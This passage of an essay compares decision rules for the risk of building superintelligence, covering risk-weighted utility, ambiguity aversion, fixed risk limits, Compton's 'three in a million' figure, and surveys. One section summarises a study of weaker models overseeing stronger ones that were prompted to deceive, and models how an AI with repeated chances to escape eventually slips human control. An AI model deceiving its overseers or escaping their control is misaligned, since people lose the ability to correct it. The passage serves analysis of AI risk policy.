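Each option in the worked example has only two outcomes, so we can square its chance of survival and multiply by the value of surviving. At a *p* of 10%, building now is worth 0.9² × 100, or 81. Delay is worth 84.0 and never building 54.2. Building now and delay tie when

$$100(1-p)^2 = 95\left[0.99\left(1-\frac{p}{2}\right)\right]^2, \quad\text{so}\quad p \approx 6.8\%.$$

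The break-even risk under expected value was 11.2%. A higher exponent lowers it further:

| Risk function | Build now is best below | Delay is best between | Never building is best above |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* (expected value) | 11.2% | 11.2% and 78.8% | 78.8% |
| *q*² | 6.8% | 6.8% and 47.5% | 47.5% |
| *q*^2.5 | 5.8% | 5.8% and 40.3% | 40.3% |
| *q*⁵ | 3.9% | 3.9% and 24.9% | 24.9% |

As the exponent grows, the thresholds approach 2.0% and 8.1%, the same thresholds as maxipok when an OK outcome means survival. At that limit, even a small difference in the chance of survival outweighs any difference in how good survival would be. Diminishing returns can also make people cautious, but by changing the values of the outcomes, which here stay at 100, 95 and 60.

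Attitudes to risk matter most when people face a choice only once. Buchak compares a coin flip that pays $10 or nothing with a certain $4. A cautious person might take the $4 if she is offered the choice once. Over hundreds of offers, the flips will almost certainly average close to $5, so nearly everyone should prefer them. Launching superintelligence is more like the single offer, because humanity can't average its results over hundreds of launches.

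### Buchak's alternative to the precautionary principle

Buchak proposes the theory as a replacement for strong precaution in climate policy. In her example, unrestricted emissions carry a 5% chance of drastic warming, worth −10,000 to future people, and a 95% chance of prosperity, worth 500. Strict limits cut the chance of drastic warming to 1% but reduce the value of the good outcome to 0. Unrestricted emissions have the higher expected value, at −25 against −100 for the limits. Under Buchak's theory with an exponent of 2.5, unrestricted emissions are worth about −764 and the limits about −248, so the limits are the better choice.

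Unlike a strict precautionary principle, this reasoning sets a maximum on what people should sacrifice. Someone with an exponent of 2.5 would accept the limits only if they reduced her prosperity by less than about 1,090 points, while someone who maximizes expected value would give up at most 421. The theory also doesn't need to separate serious harms from other harms, so the precautions it justifies never jump suddenly when a danger grows slightly. According to Buchak, the theory meets the requirements of rational choice that Peterson used to argue against precaution, as long as it always gives some weight to a higher chance of a good outcome.

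Buchak thinks many attitudes to risk are reasonable, within limits. Her rough guess is that the most cautious reasonable person gives the worse half of the possibilities five times as much weight as the better half, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6. Maximin gives the worst outcome all the weight, which she considers unreasonable. In the worked example, then, even someone near her limit would choose waiting over giving up AI at every level of risk in the defensible range.

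Buchak argues that when we choose for people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, we should assume they are as cautious as is reasonable. She compares this to driving a carpool. A driver who discovers that the seat belts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late. Nobody can ask future people how much climate risk they would accept, so she concludes that policy should be very cautious on their behalf.

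Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains such cases better. A patient can agree to a risky operation without telling the surgeon her general attitude to risk. Buchak admits she doesn't know why people may complain about too much risk but not about too little.

Our choices also affect who will exist, which creates a further difficulty. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine a woman who can have a child in her turbulent twenties or a different one in her stable thirties. The earlier child would have a risky life and grow up wanting security, while the later child would have a secure life and grow up wanting risk. Whichever child she has would favour the other choice. According to *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, there is no known way to combine people's risk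 attitudes that both respects them properly and works when the population can vary.

This difficulty is greater for AI than for climate change. In Buchak's example, future people exist and suffer from the warming. If AI drives humanity extinct, later generations never exist, so it is hard to say that anyone took a risk with their lives. The case for caution on behalf of people alive today is clearer, but many of them can be asked what risks they would accept.

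### Ellsberg's urns and the most pessimistic estimate

Risk-weighted expected utility still requires one probability for each outcome. Buchak leaves open how to apply it when the probabilities are imprecise, but she thinks a small chance of disaster would usually justify precautions if many models agree on it. Other rules deal with imprecise probabilities directly.

The main motivation for such rules came from Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at the RAND Corporation. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), he argued that many reasonable people deliberately choose in ways that no set of precise probabilities can explain. One of his experiments uses two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. The first holds 50 of each colour, and the mix in the second is not disclosed. A person wins $100 if she correctly names the colour of a ball drawn at random.

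Many people don't care which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on the first urn. Someone who prefers to bet on red from the first urn seems to think that red has less than a 50% chance in the second. But she also prefers to bet on black from the first urn, so she would have to think that black has less than a 50% chance in the second as well. Her two probabilities would add up to less than 100%, although every ball is red or black.

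Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain this by supposing that she considers a set of probabilities and judges each bet by the least favourable one. If she thinks anywhere from 30 to 70 balls in the second urn could be red, a bet on either colour has an expected value of at least $30. The same bet on the first urn has an expected value of $50. In general, if *C* is the set of probabilities, maxmin expected utility solves

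$$\max_a \min_{P\in C} \sum_o P(o\mid a)\,v(o).$$

The rule takes the pessimistic end of a range of probabilities, whereas plain maximin takes the worst outcome and ignores its probability.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences meet certain conditions behaves as if she followed this rule. Most of the conditions are standard, such as ranking all options consistently and preferring an option that does better in every state. Two are less common, and one of those allows people to value hedging. For example, someone who tosses a fair coin to decide which colour to bet on from the second urn has a 50% chance of winning, regardless of how many red balls the urn holds. She may therefore prefer the toss to choosing a colour herself.

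Expected utility rules this out through the independence axiom, which requires that if one option is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with any third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler's other less common condition weakens this axiom so that it applies only when the third option has the same value in every state and so can't serve as a hedge.

It is less certain how common Ellsberg's preferences are. In *How Much Ambiguity Aversion?*, Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve tested similar bets and found aversion to unknown odds only as a secondary phenomenon. Ellsberg's preferences may still be reasonable even if most people don't share them.

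### Why a wider range lowers the tolerable risk

If *p* is between 1% and 30%, the most pessimistic estimate for building now or later is 30%. Under maxmin expected utility, building now is therefore worth 70, delaying 79.9 and never building 57, so people should wait. The bottom of the range and the best guess don't affect the result. Building now is best only if the top of the range is at most 11.2%, and never building is best only if the top is above 78.8%.

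Under this rule, greater uncertainty can make building now unacceptable even if the best guess stays the same. With a best guess of 10%, the rule favours building now if the defensible range is 9% to 11%, but delay if the range is 5% to 15%. If the top of the range is always three times the best guess, as in the worked example, the rule allows building now only when the best guess is at most 3.7%. If research narrows the range so that the top is only 1.5 times the best guess, that limit doubles to 7.5%.

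Minimax regret is less sensitive than maxmin expected utility to the top of the range. If the range is 1% to 20%, minimax regret favours building now, whereas maxmin expected utility favours delay because 20% is above the break-even point of 11.2%.

In *Tough enough?*, a paper on how to decide long-term policy, Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) object that such rules give extreme estimates too much influence. Suppose the range for *p* is 1% to 12%. Maxmin expected utility favours delay, which is worth 0.4 points more than building now if *p* is 12% but 5.4 points less if *p* is 1%. Even if nearly all the evidence pointed towards the low end, people following the rule would still delay.

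The rule's recommendation also depends heavily on the choice of range. People should never build if the range runs up to Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of catastrophe, but should wait if it stops at 30%. A defender can reply that people only need to know whether the range ends above or below a threshold. They could easily agree that the highest defensible estimate is above 11.2% while disagreeing about whether it is 20% or 40%. But this reply doesn't help if the highest estimates cluster around a threshold.

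Pessimism doesn't always favour waiting, either. The example assumes that ten years of research would halve the danger. If it were also defensible to assume that research would achieve nothing, the worst expected value of delay would fall to 0.99 × 0.7 × 95, or 65.8. Building now would still be worth at least 70, so the rule would favour it. People who apply the rule only to the danger from AI, and use best guesses for everything else, are choosing where to be pessimistic.

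### Permitting several options

Under maximality, an option is permissible unless some other option has a higher expected value at every probability in the range, so more than one option can be permissible. In the worked example, building now is better than delay when *p* is 1% and delay is better when *p* is 30%, so both are permissible. Never building is impermissible because it is worth 57, while building now is worth at least 70 at every probability in the range.

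Stewart's method for precaution begins similarly, by keeping each option that is best on at least one estimate. Maximality is more permissive because it eliminates an option only if another option beats it on every estimate. Suppose a government could toss a coin to decide between building now and waiting, but would lose one point by tossing it. Tossing would be better than waiting if *p* is 1% and better than building now if *p* is 30%, so maximality permits it. But tossing is never the best option, so Stewart's method eliminates it.

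Of these rules, maximality is the most faithful to deep uncertainty, because it doesn't rank one option above another when the evidence favours neither. For the same reason, it gives little guidance. Two governments with the same evidence could make opposite choices, and the rule would permit both. Mogensen and Thorstad also object that a single unusual estimate is enough to make an option permissible, however badly the option does on all the others.

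Mogensen and Thorstad consider another rule, robust satisficing, which the policy analyst Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND have recommended for deep uncertainty. A robust option does acceptably well across a wide range of plausible futures, even if it is not the best in any of them. One analysis used a climate model to compare a carbon tax, subsidies for energy-efficient technology and a combination of the two across 1,611 sets of assumptions about the future. Mogensen and Thorstad also state a version for probabilities, which selects the option whose expected value is satisfactory on the largest share of the defensible probability estimates.

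To apply it to the worked example, someone must decide what counts as satisfactory and how to measure the share. The simplest measure treats equal stretches of the range from 1% to 30% equally:

| Lowest satisfactory expected value | Build now passes on | Delay passes on | Never building passes on | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 100% of the range | 100% | 100% | All three |
| 80 | 66% | Almost 100% | 0% | Delay |
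| 85 | 48% | 63% | 0% | Delay |
| 90 | 31% | 26% | 0% | Build now |

The rule is cautious only when the standard is modest. It then favours delay, which does well over most of the range of risks. Under a demanding standard, such as an expected value of 90, it favours building now, because only a low risk can give that value and building now is better at low risks.

Measuring shares of the range looks much like assigning probabilities to the estimates. If every value of *p* between 1% and 30% is equally likely to be correct, the average is 15.5%, and people could maximize expected value at that figure, with no deep uncertainty left. In reply, Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that if the evidence supports only the range as a whole, no single estimate in it is the correct one, so a share of the range is not a probability of being correct. They aren't sure how convincing this is, and people usually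 talk about AI risk as an unknown number that someone might estimate well, which counts against the argument.

Their defence of accepting satisfactory results comes from voting theory. Suppose each estimate in the range votes for the option with the highest expected value, and delay beats building now by 65% to 35%. If there are instead two almost identical plans for a delay, which split those votes evenly, building now wins with 35% against 32.5% for each plan, though only the number of plans has changed. If each estimate can approve every satisfactory option, most of those that approve one delay plan will approve the other, and delay keeps its lead.

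### Plans that people later regret

Violating the independence axiom can lead people to make plans they later want to abandon. Suppose an AI project has a 98% chance of producing only a modest system, worth 10 points, and a 2% chance that engineers will also discover a much more powerful design. If they discover it, they could still build the modest system, or they could launch the powerful one, which is equally likely to be worth 100 points or 0.

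A government that squares probabilities must decide whether to ban the launch of a powerful design before engineers have found one. A ban guarantees 10 points. Without a ban, the project has a 99% chance of yielding at least 10 points and a 1% chance of yielding 100, so it is worth 0.99² × 10 + 0.01² × 90, or 9.81, and the government prefers the ban. But if the engineers find the powerful design, a 50% chance of 100 points counts as 25, and the government will want to launch it. Expected value favours the launch both before and after the discovery.

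Someone could exploit this change of mind. The government might give up a tenth of a point to make the ban binding and, after the discovery, give up another point to cancel it. It would end up with a policy it could have had without giving up any points, so it would be worse off whatever happened.

Buchak holds that people should evaluate a whole path of choices, not each choice separately. A government that did so would adopt the ban and keep to it. This avoids the loss, but officials would have to base their decision on possibilities that are no longer open and reject a launch that looks attractive to them. A later government may also not feel bound by the plan.

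People who follow maxmin expected utility can miss a guaranteed gain in a similar way. Suppose someone offers two tickets for Ellsberg's second urn at $40 each, one paying $100 if the ball is red and the other paying $100 if it is black. A person who thinks there may be anywhere from 30 to 70 red balls values each ticket at $30, so she turns both down if she considers them separately. Together they would have cost $80 and paid $100 for certain. Maximality also permits her to turn both down, because each ticket loses money on some estimate. She can avoid the problem by judging the offers together if she knows about both in advance, but real opportunities often arrive without warning.

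### When survival could be worse than extinction

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Richard Pettigrew (2022) applies risk-weighted expected utility to people who give priority to the very long future. He assumes that the value of a future is its total human happiness minus its total suffering, where one unit is a year of extraordinarily happy life for one person.

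| Future | Value | Probability without intervention |
|---|---|---|
| A billion happy years | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| A mediocre future, or a shorter happy one | 10^11 | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% |
| A billion miserable years | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

Suppose a charity lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000 and raises the probability of each other future in proportion to how likely it already was. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, so it gains 100 times as much probability. The charity therefore raises expected value by about a billion units.

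Suppose the donor's risk function is *q*^1.5. This is only moderate caution, about that of a birdwatcher who is indifferent between certainly seeing 35 new species and a 50% chance of seeing 100 and otherwise none. The happy future is the best outcome, so its chance of one in 100,000 shrinks to a weight of about one in 30 million. The miserable future is the worst, so its weight grows by half, to about one in 7 million, almost five times that of the happy future. Saving humanity from extinction makes both futures more likely, and the extra misery outweighs the extra happiness. Pettigrew finds that this donor should prefer a charity that makes a painless extinction more likely.

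Pettigrew extends the conclusion to people who are not themselves risk-averse. In his example, the leader of eight roped climbers must decide, without consulting the others, whether to continue up a dangerous slope. Five would continue and three would turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back, because people who impose a risk of harm on a group should give extra weight to its more cautious members. If most people affected by humanity's future are cautious, the same principle might favour extinction whatever the donor's own attitude to risk.

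Pettigrew doesn't endorse this conclusion. He expects many readers to take it as a reason to reject either the assumption about value or the idea that only consequences determine whether an action is right. For example, if great art and science make a happy future more than about 2.5 times as good as its happiness alone would, a donor with an exponent of 1.5 would again prefer to prevent extinction. A more cautious donor would need a larger multiple.

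Kowalczyk and Venkatesh object that even someone who wants above all to avoid a miserable future has better options than hastening extinction, such as working against permanent totalitarianism. Whatever her attitude to risk, turning a miserable future into a good one is better than replacing it with extinction. Realistic ways of hastening extinction would also involve violence and could make a miserable future more likely. These are strong objections to acting on the argument, but they don't show that a risk-averse person who can't affect the quality of the future should always want to reduce extinction risk.

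They also show that risk-weighted expected utility can count against keeping options open. Suppose civilizations on two planets have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias, worth −100 each. Someone who squares probabilities values this gamble on one planet at −2, so she would prefer extinction there, which is worth 0. She can end civilization on her own planet now, or wait for a technology that has a 50% chance of letting her prevent civilization on the other planet too.

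Waiting has a value of −15.5, against −2 for acting now, even though it seems to offer only an advantage. Waiting lowers the chance that the other planet becomes a utopia from 70% to 35%. Squaring those chances gives that outcome a weight of about 12% instead of 49%, while the weight of a dystopia falls only from 51% to 28%. Under expected value, by contrast, a free extra choice never makes people worse off.

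Pettigrew's argument does not apply to the worked example because extinction, at 0, is the worst outcome there. Survival is always worth at least 60, so giving extra weight to the worst outcome strengthens the case for avoiding extinction. But the example also assigns 0 to catastrophes that people survive, and some of those could be worse than extinction. Suppose survival would lead to a future worth either 100 or −100. Expected value favours survival over extinction if the chance of the good future is above 50%. With squared probabilities, that chance would have to be above 71%.

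## Fixed limits on tolerable risk

Risk-weighted expected utility makes people more cautious, but a large enough benefit can still justify a serious danger. A risk limit prevents that. People first exclude every option whose probability of harm is above a set level, then choose the best of the rest. Someone who won't consider any car with a poor crash rating, and buys the one she likes most among the others, chooses in this way. If *L* is the limit, the rule solves

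$$\max_a\ \text{EV}(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{catastrophe}\mid a)\le L.$$

Benefits count only in the second step, which compares the options that remain within the limit. In the worked example, at the best guess of 10%, a limit of 7% excludes building now, and delay has the higher expected value of the two remaining options. The rule would still exclude building now if early AI could make the future a thousand times better. If every option exceeds the limit, the rule provides no way to choose between them.

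### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely may have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In Britain, a nuclear plant may not expose a member of the public to a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000, and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, collect these figures to see what regulators of the most capable AI systems could learn from them.

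If the risk falls between the two limits, the operator must make it "as low as reasonably practicable". This principle comes from a 1974 British law on health and safety at work. It usually means the operator must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

Suppose humanity adopted this framework for AI with limits of 1% and 20%. At the best guess, the risk from building now would fall between them. Delaying ten years loses 4.70 points and gains 4.05, and a loss about 1.2 times the gain is hardly grossly disproportionate. People would therefore have to wait, even though expected value narrowly favours building now. If "grossly" meant three times, they would have to wait at any risk above about 5.2%, whereas expected value favours waiting only above 11.2%.

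Regulators have set their limits in different ways. Some looked at risks that people already take, such as driving, and American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal. According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why so many use one in a million a year for an individual's risk of death. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites the engineer Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis, who noted that people's acceptance of a risk can't be separated from how they perceive it.

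Few regulators set their limits by systematically comparing costs and benefits. The maritime industry did, using company revenue as the measure of benefit. It estimated aviation's revenue per death and applied the same ratio to shipping. This method would work badly for AI because a scientific breakthrough can be worth far more to society than it earns for the company behind it.

### Accidents that kill many people

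A limit on each individual's risk is too weak when one accident could kill everyone. The common limit would allow a one-in-a-million chance every year that all eight billion people die. Häggström calculates that a single risk of that size means 8,000 deaths on average, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on".

Many regulators therefore set separate "societal" limits for accidents that kill groups of people. They plot the permitted frequency of an accident against the number of deaths, and the more people an accident could kill, the rarer it has to be.

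Countries set very different limits on the probability of deadly accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a British limit for transporting dangerous substances allows a yearly probability of one in a million, while a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels allows only one in 100 billion. If the allowed probability fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the British limit for human extinction would be about 1 in 8 trillion per year, and the Swiss limit would be 100,000 times lower. Neither authority designed its limit for extinction, and nobody could verify such a low probability for any technology.

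A limit also means little without a period of time. At one in a billion per flight-hour, a ten-hour flight has a 1-in-100-million chance of the failure, and a fleet that flies 100 million hours a year would have one about every ten years on average. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1% over a century. The *p* in the worked example is a single probability for the whole launch, so it can't be compared directly with a reactor's yearly limit.

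### The "three in a million" figure

During the Manhattan Project, some physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, and Robert Oppenheimer feared that Germany would build a bomb first. They decided to continue while trying to quantify the danger of ignition, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

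People often repeat that Compton approved the first test, in July 1945, because the odds of disaster were below three in a million. The story comes from a magazine article that the writer Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing him, and later accounts disagree about the number:

| Account | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific American | Slightly less than 1 in 3 million | The calculated risk |
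| H. C. Dudley, a physicist, in the 1970s | Three in a million | The calculated risk |
| Nautilus | Three in a million | The highest risk at which Compton would go ahead |
| Max Tegmark and his students at MIT | Less than 3 in 100,000 | The calculated risk, in a story they call apocryphal |

The largest figure is 90 times the smallest. Nautilus's reading is the most plausible because it explains the phrase "slightly less" in other accounts. On that reading, Compton set a limit of three in a million and then heard that the risk was slightly below it.

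Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical division, denied that such a probability had ever existed. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes his reply to Dudley: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In an article reissued after his death, Bethe (2020) explains that a bomb contains a great deal of inert material, which keeps the surroundings much cooler than the core. Nuclear reactions depend very strongly on temperature, so they are far less likely to spread.

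The three-in-a-million figure is therefore poor evidence of what the physicists calculated, although it may show what risk Compton would take. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone equals about 7,000 expected deaths. Yet Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* also reports that Compton told Buck it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind, which, taken literally, sets the limit at zero.

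Physics determined whether the air could burn, but the physicists could have got the answer wrong. Their report concluded that ignition was very unlikely but, as Häggström points out, ended by calling further work "highly desirable". The report dates from 1946, the year after the test, so it can't show exactly what the people in charge believed beforehand. Suppose that one such calculation in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, and that the chance of disaster is 10% when it does. The risk is then at least 1 in 10,000, more than 30 times Compton's supposed limit, even if the calculation gives a zero chance of disaster.

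### A "Compton constant" for AI

In 2025 the physicist Tegmark called on AI companies to make a similar calculation before they build superintelligence. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which he wrote with three students, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that such an AI escapes human control. He thinks companies should take responsibility for calculating it rigorously, according to News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he hopes that a figure agreed by several companies would create political pressure for safety measures, and he himself puts the danger at 90%.

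Tegmark and his students tested how well weaker AI models can oversee stronger ones in games. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which come from chess. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points out of eleven. They estimate that with a 400-point gap between the models, oversight would succeed 9.4% of the time in a wargame and 51.7% of the time in a debate, where a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

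These results suggest that overseeing a much more capable system is hard, but they don't estimate the risk from a real one, because the researchers prompted models to deceive and simulated only single steps of oversight. Games are also better suited to measuring high failure rates than very low ones. A few hundred games are enough to show that oversight fails about half the time, but researchers would need about three million games without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a million games.

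They also work out what happens if an AI has repeated chances to escape. If the chance of losing control is *p* each time and the opportunities come at intervals of *τ*, the time until loss of control becomes as likely as not is

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-p)}\,\tau.$$

With a 1-in-10,000 chance every day, that takes 19 years. With the same chance once a year, it takes about 6,900 years.

### Proposed limits on extinction risk

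Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, has proposed one of the strictest numerical limits. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025), he argues that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow.

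That multiple depends on the period over which the risk is spread. Ten percent, a typical estimate from the people who run AI companies, is ten million times one in 100 million. Spread over a century, 10% is about 0.1% a year, which gives Russell's multiples. If the danger falls within the next decade, as Hubinger thinks it may, the multiples are ten times larger than his.

Russell gave a second reason when he testified in December 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports that he wanted confidence that the risk from AI is no worse than the background risk from threats such as asteroids. He put the risk humanity would accept at about one in 100 million a year.

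The comparison with asteroids is the better argument. The step from meltdowns to extinction tightens the limit by a factor of only 10 to 100, although extinction would kill vastly more people. A risk no larger than the one from asteroids would hardly change humanity's prospects. But people also live with much larger man-made risks, which AI might reduce. In the worked example, the background risk is about 0.1% a year. An AI that carried a one-off risk of 1 in 10,000 but ended this background risk would offset the added risk in about five weeks, yet Russell's limit could still forbid it.

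The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction from continued AI development that a person would accept. Häggström reports that Aaronson's own is 2%, because so much else threatens humanity and AI might help. This is a break-even risk, since it should fall if the other dangers fall. Häggström gives no exact figure for his own parameter, but says it lies far above 10^−30 and far below the current danger, which he puts in double-digit percentages.

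Any such limit has to cover the whole programme, because the risks of successive models add up. Keeping the total below 2% over 35 releases would mean a risk of at most about 1 in 1,700 for each release.

*On extinction risk over time and AI*, an online post, argues that the limit should be zero because risks accumulate. It claims that people who accept a risk of extinction once will find reasons to accept another, until one of the risks comes true. The post allows exceptions if AI lowers the overall risk or if the alternative is worse than extinction. A commenter replied that launching AI differs from other risks in the series because a successful launch might make later ones unnecessary.

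The argument also assumes that the risks don't shrink. If people accepted a 1% risk, then 0.5%, then 0.25%, and kept halving it, the total risk would stay below 2%. Accumulation is a good reason to limit the total risk, but it doesn't show that the limit must be zero.

### Probabilities, capabilities and "acceptable" risk

Russell has asked governments to set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*. Separate limits need care because the risks they allow add up. American regulators once allowed a rocket launch a risk of 30 in a million from each of debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total.

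AI companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds instead of fixed limits on risk. A capability threshold requires stronger safeguards once a model can do something specific, such as give useful help to someone making a biological weapon. Companies can test for abilities much more reliably than they can estimate the probability of a disaster. But a capability threshold doesn't by itself measure how much risk remains, and two companies with the same threshold may be accepting very different levels of risk.

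Koessler and colleagues propose setting limits on both risk and capabilities. A company would first set a limit on the probability and severity of harm. It would then work out how a model could cause that harm, and which capabilities would push the risk over the limit. Suppose the limit allows a model to add 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack, and analysts estimate that a model with certain capabilities would add 1 in 1,000. The company would then need safeguards that remove at least 90% of the added risk.

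A fixed limit on risk would let a company treat different dangers consistently, so that it didn't unknowingly tolerate ten times more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Setting the limit in advance would also make it harder for the company to decide, once a profitable model is ready, that its risk is acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues consider risk estimates too unreliable to determine decisions about AI on their own. They want probability limits to inform those decisions, which they think should rest mainly on capability thresholds for now. They also think that regulators have more right than companies to decide how much risk society should bear.

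At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for "intolerable" risk, which they could define by capabilities, probabilities or safeguards. The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by June 2024 all used capabilities, as did their 2025 versions. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also lets companies set their own levels. Companies define risk tiers mainly by what a model can do, may add probability estimates, and should go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable. The code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, so one company could accept a risk of 1 in 1,000 while another accepts no more than 1 in 1,000,000.

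### What surveys ask

If the public ought to decide how much risk is acceptable, researchers could survey people about that directly. Surveys about AI usually measure how likely respondents think a catastrophe is instead.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of the audience at a March 2026 Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Kestin and Soares asked attendees how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both before and after the talk. The median answer rose from the 40–60% band to 60–80%. A similar question put to AI researchers in 2023, without the condition about unimpeded companies, had a median answer of 5% and an average of 16.2%.

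The Harvard audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction, so its answers are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. They are also not evidence of how much risk anyone would accept, since someone who puts the danger at 70% might tolerate 10% or none. The lowest band, "Under 5%", was labelled "very unlikely or impossible" and covered nearly every limit proposed for AI. A person who thought the risk was 4% would have ticked the same box as one who thought it was one in a billion.

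The poll also asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and 96% agreed after the event. In a 2023 poll of 1,001 American voters, 70% agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates. People who agree that a danger deserves priority could still favour almost any limit on the risk. To find out what limit they would accept, a survey would have to state the harm, the period and what people would give up by refusing the risk. The period matters because accepting a risk every year is quite different from accepting it for a single launch.

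### Added risk and total risk

Consider a one-off limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability of existential catastrophe in the worked example. Whether an option passes can depend on which catastrophes count. At the best guess of 10%, the figures are:

| What the limit covers | Build now | Build after ten years | Never build | Options that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes that AI causes | 10% | 4.95% | 0% | Never build |
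| All catastrophes | 10% | 5.95% | 5% | None |
| Increase over never building | 5 points | 0.95 points | 0 | Never build |

Building now and delaying both carry at least 95 times the permitted risk, whether or not background risk counts. If it does count, never building also exceeds the limit, because its 5% risk is 500 times what is allowed. A limit on total risk therefore rules out every option, even though people have to choose one.

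If *p* is only 1%, building now still exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the risk of catastrophes that AI causes, by a factor of 100. But it lowers the total risk from 5% to 1%, so it meets the same limit applied to the increase in total risk. Delay meets that limit too, so the choice would be building now, which has the highest expected value. The limit on the increase permits building now at any *p* up to about 5%, while the limit on catastrophes that AI causes permits it only up to 0.01%.

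A limit on the increase in risk makes sense for someone who cares only about whether humanity survives. Someone who thinks that a company may not kill people, even if it saves more people from other dangers, has more reason to prefer a limit on the risk that AI causes.

When AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues favour counting the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks. But they warn that the baseline is often unclear. It could be a world without AI, a world with today's AI, or a world with the systems that competitors are about to release. If each company includes its rivals' expected systems in the baseline, each can justify acting recklessly by assuming that the others will.

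### Enforcing a limit

In the worked example, every defensible estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe is far above 1 in 10,000. People who disagreed about which of those estimates is right would therefore still agree that a limit of 1 in 10,000 forbids building now.

Real estimates fall on both sides of the limit. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists a figure below 0.01% for LeCun, 10% for Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and 46% for Christiano. A regulator who trusted LeCun would approve the launch and one who trusted either of the others would forbid it, even if they agreed on the limit. Growiec and Prettner report that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus attribute about three percentage points of extinction risk by 2100 to AI. However, averaging many opinions doesn't make the result accurate enough to compare with 1 in 10,000.

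A company under pressure to launch could also adjust its risk estimate to fit the limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate among independent assessors, so that none of them controls the result. For a biological attack, one might judge the chance that a terrorist comes up with a workable plan, another the chance that he obtains the material, and others the chances that he multiplies, prepares and releases it. But errors in the separate estimates compound. If the assessors give each of the five steps a 10% chance of success, given that the earlier ones succeed, the total is 1 in 100,000. If each chance is really 30%, the total is about 1 in 400, or 243 times higher.

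A regulator could instead require the highest defensible estimate to be below the limit. This would put the burden of proof on developers, who would need far better evidence than they have. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) notes that moving from everyday reliability to the reliability of aviation takes a massive increase in rigour and evidence. Aviation engineers can also learn from crashes, but nobody would be alive to learn from an AI system that caused human extinction.

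## Whether the rule can be separated from values and beliefs

Suppose two people put the risk of catastrophe from an AI launch at 10%, and one would go ahead while the other would refuse. They may follow different rules, or they may both be maximizing expected value, with the one who refuses thinking that life without AI is nearly as good as life with it. The worked example avoids this ambiguity by holding values and beliefs constant. With real people, an observer has only their choices and what they say about them, and a single choice usually fits several combinations of rule, values and beliefs.

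### Rewriting maxipok and maximin as values

Maxipok is the easiest rule to rewrite. If every OK outcome has a utility of 1 and every existential catastrophe has a utility of 0, then

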